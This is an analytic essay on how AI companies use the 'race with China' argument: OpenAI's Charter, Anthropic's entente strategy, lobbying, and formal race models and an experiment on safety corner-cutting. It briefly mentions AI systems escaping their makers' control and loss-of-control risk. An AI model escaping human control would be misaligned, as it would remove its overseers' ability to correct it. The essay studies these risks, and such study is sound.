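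The argument for "someone other than Google" became an argument for someone other than Musk, and then for someone other than OpenAI. Any founder who distrusts the existing companies can make the same case for starting another, and each new company strengthens the claim that AI is coming anyway. One commenter on the email collection argues that Musk intensified a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. That is probably an overstatement, because Google's other AI laboratory and Facebook's were already buying tens of thousands of chips, according to an estimate Sutskever sent Musk in 2017.

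China came into the discussion in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "Maybe another reason to change course," he wrote. Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit in 2018 and eventually to a "government project". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself. But the founders would very likely have looked for investors even without Beijing's plan. A week before Musk's email, Sutskever had asked to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would need up to $10 billion of hardware.

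Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman also warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

The founding argument was certainly useful for hiring, but there is also some evidence that it was sincere. Brockman hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", then added in brackets that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. In 2018 he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Even Altman's first email may have been partly a pitch, since he was writing to a very rich man who worried about AI. The 2017 letter from Sutskever and Brockman is better evidence of sincerity. They risked losing their most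 important backer over the question of control, and they admitted, as people rarely do in a sales pitch, that the prospect of making money in two or three years had been driving their decisions.

### The promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that followed from the right-winner argument. If the goal is for a careful group to build AGI first, it shouldn't matter which careful group does. OpenAI was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

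In 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, it repeated in a draft announcement that it would merge with a competing project to help it win, even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts" to investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and said that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

But OpenAI alone would decide whether the promise took effect, because it would judge whether a competitor shared its values, how close that competitor was, and what "assisting" meant in each case. It also wrote in the same Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a principled reason to stay in the race until it stepped aside.

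In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that after dismissing him, the directors approached Anthropic about merging the two companies, and that Amodei declined. It isn't clear whether the directors had the Charter in mind.

OpenAI has since moved away from the promise without formally cancelling it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, since companies can collaborate for a while and then go back to competing. Euronews (2026) noted that the new document did not mention stepping aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work and its public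 policy, though the Charter was still on its website that month.

Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain this change. Something he wrote elsewhere may explain it. He compared AGI to the "ring of power" in The Lord of the Rings, and said that the only answer was to share the technology widely, "and for no one to have the ring". The Charter's promise assumes that one good project should win, so someone who wants no winner might reasonably drop it. But wanting no winner also weakens the original reason for hurrying, because Altman's 2015 email was about who should reach AGI first.

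Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jurors found only that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whose account of the mission was right.

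### Requests to the White House

By March 2025, OpenAI was presenting China as the rival in its public case. The White House had asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI opened its submission by describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI said the right plan would ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevailed over the party's authoritarian AI. On its website, OpenAI summed up the aim as "freedom of intelligence", which it said needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

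The American Bazaar lists the five strategies in OpenAI's submission. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in it and finds that OpenAI invokes the rivalry in every proposal. The table shows the China argument for each proposal and what OpenAI stood to gain.

| Request | How beating China came into it | What OpenAI stood to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter federal regulation, with relief from state AI laws | Chinese developers carry no such burden | Fewer obligations |
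| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the material anyway | A defence against authors and newspapers who were suing it |
| Exports of "democratic AI" | Other countries would otherwise build on Chinese systems | New markets, with Chinese competitors shut out of some |
| Faster building of data centres and power supply | The country with more computing power leads | Cheaper and earlier computing power |
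| More use of AI by government | Slow agencies would leave the country behind | A very large customer |

The race adds most to the case for data centres, because computing power limits what a country can train and run. It adds much less to the case for a copyright exception, which OpenAI would have wanted even if China had no AI industry. If Chinese companies train on every book ever published without paying, American companies may need the books too, but it doesn't follow that they should get them for free.

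The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, accused OpenAI of going "full jingoism in the first paragraph" and headed his discussion of its regulatory proposal "OpenAI Requests Immunity". His criticism is harsh, but OpenAI's tone did change. In its Charter, OpenAI named no country, said its primary duty was to humanity, and promised a "global community" to address AGI. By 2025 it was listing law among the threats to the public's freedom, although Altman had offered in 2015 to support all regulation.

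OpenAI does seem to accept some costs for its view of China, since it loses customers by blocking access to its models from there. It also kept making the argument after the Action Plan appeared. In a follow-up that October, OpenAI (2025) praised the plan for recognising that America's lead depends on "chips, data, talent and energy", which are also the four things the company most needs to buy or hire.

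### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founding argument resembles the one in Altman's first email, except that OpenAI takes Google's place. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, that researchers can study the dangers of frontier models properly only if they have such models, and that governments and competitors listen to companies that matter in the market. It concludes that having a careful company at the frontier is better than leaving the frontier to careless ones, and it calls this a bet.

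Whether Anthropic's bet is a good one depends on how much the company speeds up everyone else. If other companies would have built the same models within a few months, taking part does little harm, and the added care may well justify it. If a strong new competitor makes all of them spend more and release sooner, the harm could outweigh the benefit of that care. Anthropic can't easily measure this effect, and it has a commercial reason to assume it is small.

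Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei explained how he fits a race with China into this reasoning. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked how he could favour export controls after warning about racing. Amodei answered that accelerating leaves less time to be careful, whereas holding back the adversary creates more. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be in front.

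He treats a lead as extra time, which makes his position more coherent than it first looks. He is particularly worried about a close race, in which neither side can risk stopping for anything. He said that American companies can at least all come under one law, but that no authority stands above the United States and China. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", and admitted that his own plan might be futile.

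A lead is only useful, though, if whoever holds it is willing to give some of it up by slowing down. A company or government with a two-year lead will be under pressure to keep all of it. A company will also face pressure from domestic competitors who are two weeks behind, and export controls don't slow them down.

### The entente strategy and Tegmark's objection

Amodei had published the fuller plan in October 2024, in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Most of it describes the cures and growth that AI might bring, but near the end he asks how democracies could come out ahead. He proposed an "entente strategy", which according to Transformer he credited to a draft from RAND, an American research organisation. It has four steps:

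1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for chips, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It gains a clear lead, even if only for a while.
2. The coalition uses the lead to achieve military superiority. This is the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support for its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
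4. Its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain as everyone else.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, replied that month in an essay called "The Hopium Wars". He argued that researchers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the competition a suicide race, because everyone loses if anyone builds AGI before researchers can control it, whereas the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser. He thought governments should instead pursue powerful AI tools that people can control, and that each should require its own companies to meet safety standards. He thought both Washington and Beijing had selfish reasons to do this, since neither wants to lose power to a machine.

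Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control AGI. If six months of careful work is enough, Amodei's two-year lead is several times longer than needed. If it takes ten years, export controls could not plausibly create a long enough lead, and the rapid scaling in step one brings the disaster closer. Neither man gives good evidence for how long it will take. Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness, because a government that doubts the danger, or thinks its engineers can handle it, has no selfish reason to hold back.

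Step four would also have a problem even if control were easy. A nuclear-armed state that sees itself becoming permanently inferior may not wait for a good offer. It could attack data centres or threaten war while it still can, and it has more reason to do so the better the plan works.

In 2026, Amodei revised parts of the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would still share chips and deny them to adversaries, but they would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another, and help each other through AI-driven unemployment. To join, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He hopes the entire world will eventually join. He also described higher stakes than before, writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

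The essay partly addresses Tegmark's concern. Amodei wants independent testers to examine every model above a certain size for four dangers, including loss of control, and he wants governments to have the power to block a release. The coalition would then have a way to tell that it was about to finish a suicide race. It would still have to be willing to stop while a rival caught up, and Amodei doesn't say how long it should wait.

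### Two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic based requests to American policymakers on the strategy. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the world in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company makes a leap in capability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI supports the world economy, and the American lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it. In the second scenario, Washington has let its controls weaken. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing puts them to use faster than its rivals do, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

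Anthropic wants the government to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and to support exports of American AI. It also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It argues that the American lead in computing power is already large, citing an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

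The paper is more careful about racing than most. The company warns that a neck-and-neck contest would push developers on both sides to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, but later says the race for AI leadership is "in large part a race for compute".

Its main weakness is the choice of scenarios, which leaves open whether the good one is safe. Neither scenario includes a serious accident or a loss of control. There is no third scenario in which the two countries agree to slow down, or in which America gains its lead and uses it badly. In the interview with Schneider, Amodei had valued a lead partly because it would allow six months for safety. In the 2028 paper, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, but the paper doesn't assign anyone to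 use any of it to slow down.

All three requests would help Anthropic as a business. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation protects its models from cheap imitation, and export support enlarges its market. Still, there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believes the argument. In 2025 it gave up revenue by ending sales to Chinese-owned companies, even those based outside China. In February 2026 it put its government business at risk by refusing to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. That refusal is consistent with caring about democratic limits as well as American strength. Its support for compulsory testing is weaker evidence, because the tests would also bind its competitors, and a large company can bear the cost more easily than a newcomer.

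### Advertisements and elections

Other companies have made a much simpler version of the argument to voters and politicians. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post. Transformer reports that it read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and included a code linking to a letter and a five-point plan.

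Scale AI prepared data for training AI models and had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. Wang had also warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country quickest to bring AI into warfare "wins". He had made the case for years, so he probably believed it. But his belief never conflicted with his company's interests, so outsiders have no way to test whether it was sincere.

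In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay which warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. He then started a hedge fund of the same name that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund at over $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his warning, which is a reason for caution, but someone who believed the forecast would also invest in it.

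Meta's record is easier to question. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Two years later, when senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race with China in 2025. The group's chief executive argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

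During the same period, Meta was giving away its Llama models, which anyone in China could download and adapt. This is hard to reconcile with a fear that China might gain an edge from American technology. Meta could answer that the world is better off building on American models than on Chinese ones, which is the same argument Trump's officials make for exporting chips. Meta would find it harder to explain why it described China's progress as a danger just when senators were considering new rules for the company.

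Companies have put the most money into elections. In August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that may raise and spend unlimited money if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer, the group raised over $100 million to help politicians with a "pro-AI agenda" and to fight policies that it thinks would let China pull ahead. Meta set up two more super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. Americans vote in the midterms on 3 November 2026, so nobody can yet say what the money achieved. Even after the vote, it will be difficult to separate the effect of the China argument from that of the advertising budget.

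In 2015, Brockman wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any one group winning. He may since have sincerely concluded that an American victory is humanity's best chance, but he also helps run a company that would benefit from lighter rules.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two companies that warn about China are therefore funding opposite sides of the domestic debate over AI regulation.

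### Microsoft rejects the race

Microsoft has tried to promise the same benefits without a race. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, published an essay called "Towards Humanist Superintelligence". He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and said Microsoft would build very capable AI that stayed within limits and worked on particular problems, with people in control. He promised better medical diagnosis and plentiful clean energy, so his argument is close to a pure benefits-first one. He also announced a new superintelligence team, which he would lead.

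The timing suggests a commercial reason as well. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted it from pursuing AGI on its own until a revised agreement lifted the restriction the previous month. Microsoft was entering a crowded field late and needed to avoid looking like just another competitor. A company that sells to hospitals, banks and governments also has good reason to sound calm.

Microsoft otherwise behaves much like the companies that do talk about racing. It invested $13 billion in OpenAI and planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres in its 2025 financial year. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that whether America or China "wins this race" would depend mostly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Microsoft also belongs to an industry council that lobbied against stronger export controls.

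Suleyman's essay does commit Microsoft to building systems for particular purposes, such as diagnosis, which are easier to test and limit than a system built to do everything. That would be a real difference if the company keeps to it. In December 2025 he went further and said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape its makers' control. As with OpenAI's promise to step aside, the company itself would decide when the promise applied.

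## What incentives does the argument create?

Microsoft's promise to stop developing dangerous systems is easy to keep until a competitor is about to overtake the company. A company's or government's response at that point depends partly on how bad it thinks losing would be, and the right-winner argument is largely a claim about that. Several researchers have built mathematical models of technology races to study how such beliefs affect how careful the racers are. The models leave out most of what happens inside a real company or ministry, but they let researchers change one assumption at a time and see what follows.

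### Enmity and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

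A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The forms of the argument differ largely in the value of e. For someone who holds only the benefits-first argument, e is 0. That person still has a reason to hurry, because delay postpones the benefits, but the model leaves this out. The right-winner argument raises e, and the worse it makes the rival sound, the higher e goes.

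The model also assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a number µ, which determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins, but when µ is small, almost any team can win by being reckless.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. This is less strange than it sounds, since a company can know how many researchers it has without knowing how hard AGI is to build. A team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has taken on extra risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

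s = µ / (e × n)

If the result is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Below 1, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves everyone's safety.

Armstrong and colleagues work out two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where every team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
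| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages are high because µ is low, which makes recklessness as useful as skill. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 3, the three risks fall to 0%, 15% and 30%. The percentages are not forecasts, and nobody knows what µ is for real AI development. It may also differ between technical approaches, and the paper suggests steering research towards approaches where teams gain very little by taking risks.

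Enmity has a more reliable effect, raising the risk in all three cases. Extra teams also raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. In the other cases, a founder who starts a new company because the existing ones seem untrustworthy makes the race more dangerous, both by adding a team and because that team has high enmity. The paper recommends merging teams, which is close to what OpenAI promised in its Charter.

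More surprisingly, the teams are always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 0.6 chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. It therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader were any more careful.

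This supports Amodei's view that a close race is the most dangerous kind and that whoever is ahead can use the lead to improve safety. It also shows that halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, which he mentions less often.

It is hard to say which of the three cases is closest to reality. AI companies publish test scores for their new models, so they know roughly where their competitors stand. Governments know less, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two states may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues admit, it makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

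### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A careful developer has a 0.4 chance of beating its only rival, and if it wins, its AI is safe with probability 0.95. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning to 0.6 but lowers the probability that its AI is safe to 0.8. The rival's AI is safe with probability 0.8 in either case. The developer values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe success at v, which equals 1 − e above.

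If the developer is careful, the race is worth 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 × v to it, or 0.38 + 0.48v. If it cuts corners, the race is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × v, or 0.48 + 0.32v. Cutting corners is therefore worth more to the developer only if v is below 0.625.

| Worth of the rival's safe success (v) | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners | Better choice for the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
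| 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Be careful |
| 0.625 | 0.68 | 0.68 | No difference |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | Cut corners |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 | Cut corners |

The chance that somebody's AI arrives safely is 0.86 if the developer is careful and 0.80 if it cuts corners, whatever the value of v. The technology, the rival and the odds are the same in every row of the table, so the developer's incentive to add six percentage points of risk comes entirely from the low value it places on the rival's success.

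That opinion may be sincere and even correct. Someone who thinks a dictatorship with powerful AI would permanently end political freedom might set v at 0.2, and by that person's values cutting corners is the right decision. But the extra risk falls on everyone, including people in other countries who would set v close to 1 and had no say in the decision.

A developer can also have a reason to cut corners even if it doesn't dislike its rival. Suppose the rival is careless, and its AI would be safe with probability 0.3. The chance of a safe outcome is then 0.56 if the developer is careful and 0.60 if it cuts corners, because cutting corners makes the more dangerous rival less likely to win. In this example, cutting corners makes the world safer whenever the rival's chance of being safe is below 0.5. This is the best argument for hurrying, and it depends on evidence about how careful the rival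 is.

The developer does better by cutting corners whenever the rival's chance of being safe, multiplied by v, is less than 0.5. A speaker can therefore make the case without claiming anything extreme. If the rival's AI is safe with probability 0.7 and its safe success is worth 0.7, the product is 0.49, so the developer should cut corners, even though doing so lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 0.80 to 0.76. A speech that describes the rival as both somewhat reckless and somewhat sinister may encourage more risk than one that makes only one of these charges.

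Now suppose that each side believes the other's AI has less than an even chance of being safe, and both cut corners for that reason. Whoever wins, the AI is safe with probability 0.80, compared with 0.95 if both had been careful. If the two sides are equally capable, neither has improved its chance of winning. Each can also see the other cutting corners, which will look like proof that its own distrust was justified.

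The example depends on how much speed a developer gains by being careless. If cutting corners raised its chance of winning only from 0.4 to 0.45, doing so would never be worthwhile, even for a developer that saw no value in its rival's success. Some precautions may make as little difference to the race. A week of testing before a release probably loses a company very few customers, so a company that skips it and blames the race should have to explain what it would have lost by waiting.

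Commercial competition creates enmity between companies even when no one makes the argument. A company usually earns little from a competitor's success, so its owners may already act as though they see little value in a competitor winning. The argument may matter more to people whose views aren't decided by their salaries or shares, such as safety researchers deciding whether to object to a release, officials deciding whether to delay one, and voters. If they come to see losing as the company does, no one is left to argue for caution.

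### When is a lead safer?

A developer that fears a careless rival can also try to slow the rival down. Suppose export controls raised the careful developer's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, and it kept all its precautions. The chance of a safe outcome would rise from 0.86 to 0.89. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's support for the controls, and it is much better than the reasoning for cutting corners. But it assumes that the rival stays as careful as before. If the rival responded by dropping so many precautions that its AI had only a 0.6 chance of being safe, the chance of a safe outcome would fall to 0.81, which is lower than it would have been without the controls.

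*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when a lagging state would gamble like this. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and who learns faster depends partly on luck. At each point, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology without risk. Both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster, but the greater the enmity between them, the weaker this preference is.

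In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the state that is behind waits if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if it is too far behind to have much hope of winning. In those conditions, the danger grows if it catches up. But if the two are very hostile and the laggard's technology is good enough that it could win by cutting corners, it does so, because it has little other chance. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can compete without gambling. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares this laggard to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cheating.

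When enmity is very low, both states can wait until the technology is safe, so the risk is zero whether or not one is ahead. Higher enmity sometimes leaves the risk unchanged but never lowers it. The paper's example is that Russia might cut corners on safety to beat an American weapons programme, while Britain would be unlikely to.

A strategy that combines a large lead with talk of total victory can undermine itself. A large enough lead may well discourage the rival, but a government that says its rival will be powerless after losing gives that rival a reason to gamble as long as it has any chance of winning. Biden's officials wanted as large a lead as possible, which fits the first half of the model's advice, while Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance doesn't follow the second. The model doesn't show how big a lead would have to be in practice. Stafford and colleagues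 warn against using it as a reason to widen or close the gap between great powers, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity is low, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between roughly 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader can hold back too. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start taking a chance they had previously refused. Further improvements eventually lower the overall risk, and they do so sooner when enmity is high, because very hostile states would have deployed the technology anyway. So the advice to share safety methods with rivals, which follows from the race to the top, is probably right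 for methods that remove most of a danger but less certain for those that remove a little.

### How soon is the prize?

In most versions of the argument, the race has a deadline, or at least seems close to its finish. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study what difference this makes in *To regulate or not*. In their model, racers work through many rounds of development towards a large final prize and earn smaller sums from their products on the way. Racers that skip precautions save money and move faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example, but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Racers tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

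When the final prize is close and much bigger than the sums earned on the way, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback for a racer that is careless throughout:

- Below 33%, the racers are careless, and as a group they are better off that way. Moving 1.5 times as fast is worth a one-in-three chance of losing everything.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway, because a careless racer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize.
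- Above 78%, the danger is so great that they choose to be careful without any rules.

Regulation helps only between 33% and 78%. Above 78% it changes nothing, because racers are already careful by choice, and below 33% it costs them money. Critics of racing tend to leave out this point in its favour. But more racers widen the range where regulation helps, and with enough of them, the range where they are careful by choice disappears.

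When the prize is far off, careful behaviour mostly wins, because racers have more to lose from setbacks and getting caught than to gain from finishing early. A racer that starts out careful and then copies its competitor's last move also does well. Han and colleagues find that such racers can be too careful, and that encouraging some risk when the danger is low would leave them better off.

The expected date of the prize therefore matters a great deal. A company that expects AGI in 2050 has years of product sales to protect, while one that expects it in 2028 might reasonably risk all those sales to get there first. Talk of AGI being close could make competitors less careful even if nobody criticizes the rival. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about the race, and about how close AGI is, might strongly influence what happens, but they leave this for future work.

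Their case for carelessness is also limited because they define "social welfare" as the average earnings of the racers. This leaves out patients who would have received a cure sooner and bystanders whom a failed system would have hurt. Under their formula, carelessness that tripled a racer's speed would be worthwhile up to a 67% chance of losing everything. Nobody should accept that risk on behalf of a city, even though an investor with many start-ups might.

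In models of the AI race, competition can produce dangerous behaviour even without any talk of nations or values. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Presumably each firm would rather build a dangerous AGI itself than face the same danger from someone else's. They also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes things worse, because the industry then spends more of the pool on speed and less on safety. These findings count against blaming the argument for everything that goes wrong.

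### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that racers calculate, or at least copy others who do well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

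In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

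Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

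In the 10% group, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The researchers added this group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This result is weak evidence that people respond to danger only when it is very low, because the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. For example, about 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups in later rounds was no longer statistically significant.

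The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always play Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group, and can expect about 99 units. The incentive to be slightly less careful than the other player was therefore large in every group. Real AI markets rarely leave whoever comes second so much worse off, though a race for a decisive strategic advantage would.

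The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, so these results are suggestive at best. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play Unsafe if the other player had done so in the previous round. In one of the simpler models, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. This could be because carelessness spreads through retaliation or fear, or because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In another analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

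The result in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people play Unsafe, is less well supported. It comes from a model in which players who were further ahead played Unsafe less often if both players had just played Safe. This result was barely statistically significant when the researchers accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was that leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Stafford and colleagues' worry about frustrated competitors who have fallen behind is still reasonable, but this experiment adds only a little evidence for it.

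People who played Unsafe in the first round were more likely to play it later. To explain this, the researchers built a model with four types of player: one always safe, one always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the other player's last move. The model reproduces the broad pattern, with always-unsafe players doing best at 10%, unsafe-starting copiers at 60% and safe-starting copiers at 90%. But the version that fits the data best assumes a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency to copy what succeeds, so it doesn't explain individual choices very well.

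The sums at stake were small, and a setback hurt only the player who had been careless. The experiment can't show whether a company whose AI could harm millions of strangers would be more careful than these players, out of conscience or fear of prosecution, or less careful, because others would suffer most of the damage.

### Does the word itself matter?

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk between groups. Every player faced one opponent, competed for the same prize, and read the same instructions about a "technological race" and "supremacy". The results therefore describe how people behave in a race, but can't show whether calling something a race makes them behave differently. The formal models can't show this either, because enmity is one of their assumptions.

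A direct test would keep the payoffs the same and change the wording. Researchers could tell half the pairs that they were racing for supremacy and the other half that they were two companies developing a technology at the same time. If the first group played Unsafe more often, the framing itself would have had an effect. To test the right-winner argument, researchers could tell some participants that the other player was careless or hostile and tell others that the player was responsible, while a computer made the same moves for both groups. They could also pay the loser half the prize if the winner avoided a setback, which would lower enmity as Armstrong and colleagues define it. Comparing the effect of the money with the effect of the wording would show how much the speeches add to the existing incentives.

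Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because players who have known about a race for ten minutes may be more sensitive to wording than executives who have thought about their competitors every day for years. An official hearing about AI for the first time might react to wording more like the players.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The specialists rated "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states rushing out unsafe systems in an AI "race", among the five most severe. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) by 2030 at 16.6% if nobody took further measures. They thought practical measures could bring that chance below 10%.

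These are opinions about competition, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how much of the danger came from the way people talk about it. The opinions also aren't fully independent of the models. Han, who helped build one of the models and conceive the experiment, is a co-author of the study, and many of the co-authors also answered its questions.

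## Would going slower cost lives?

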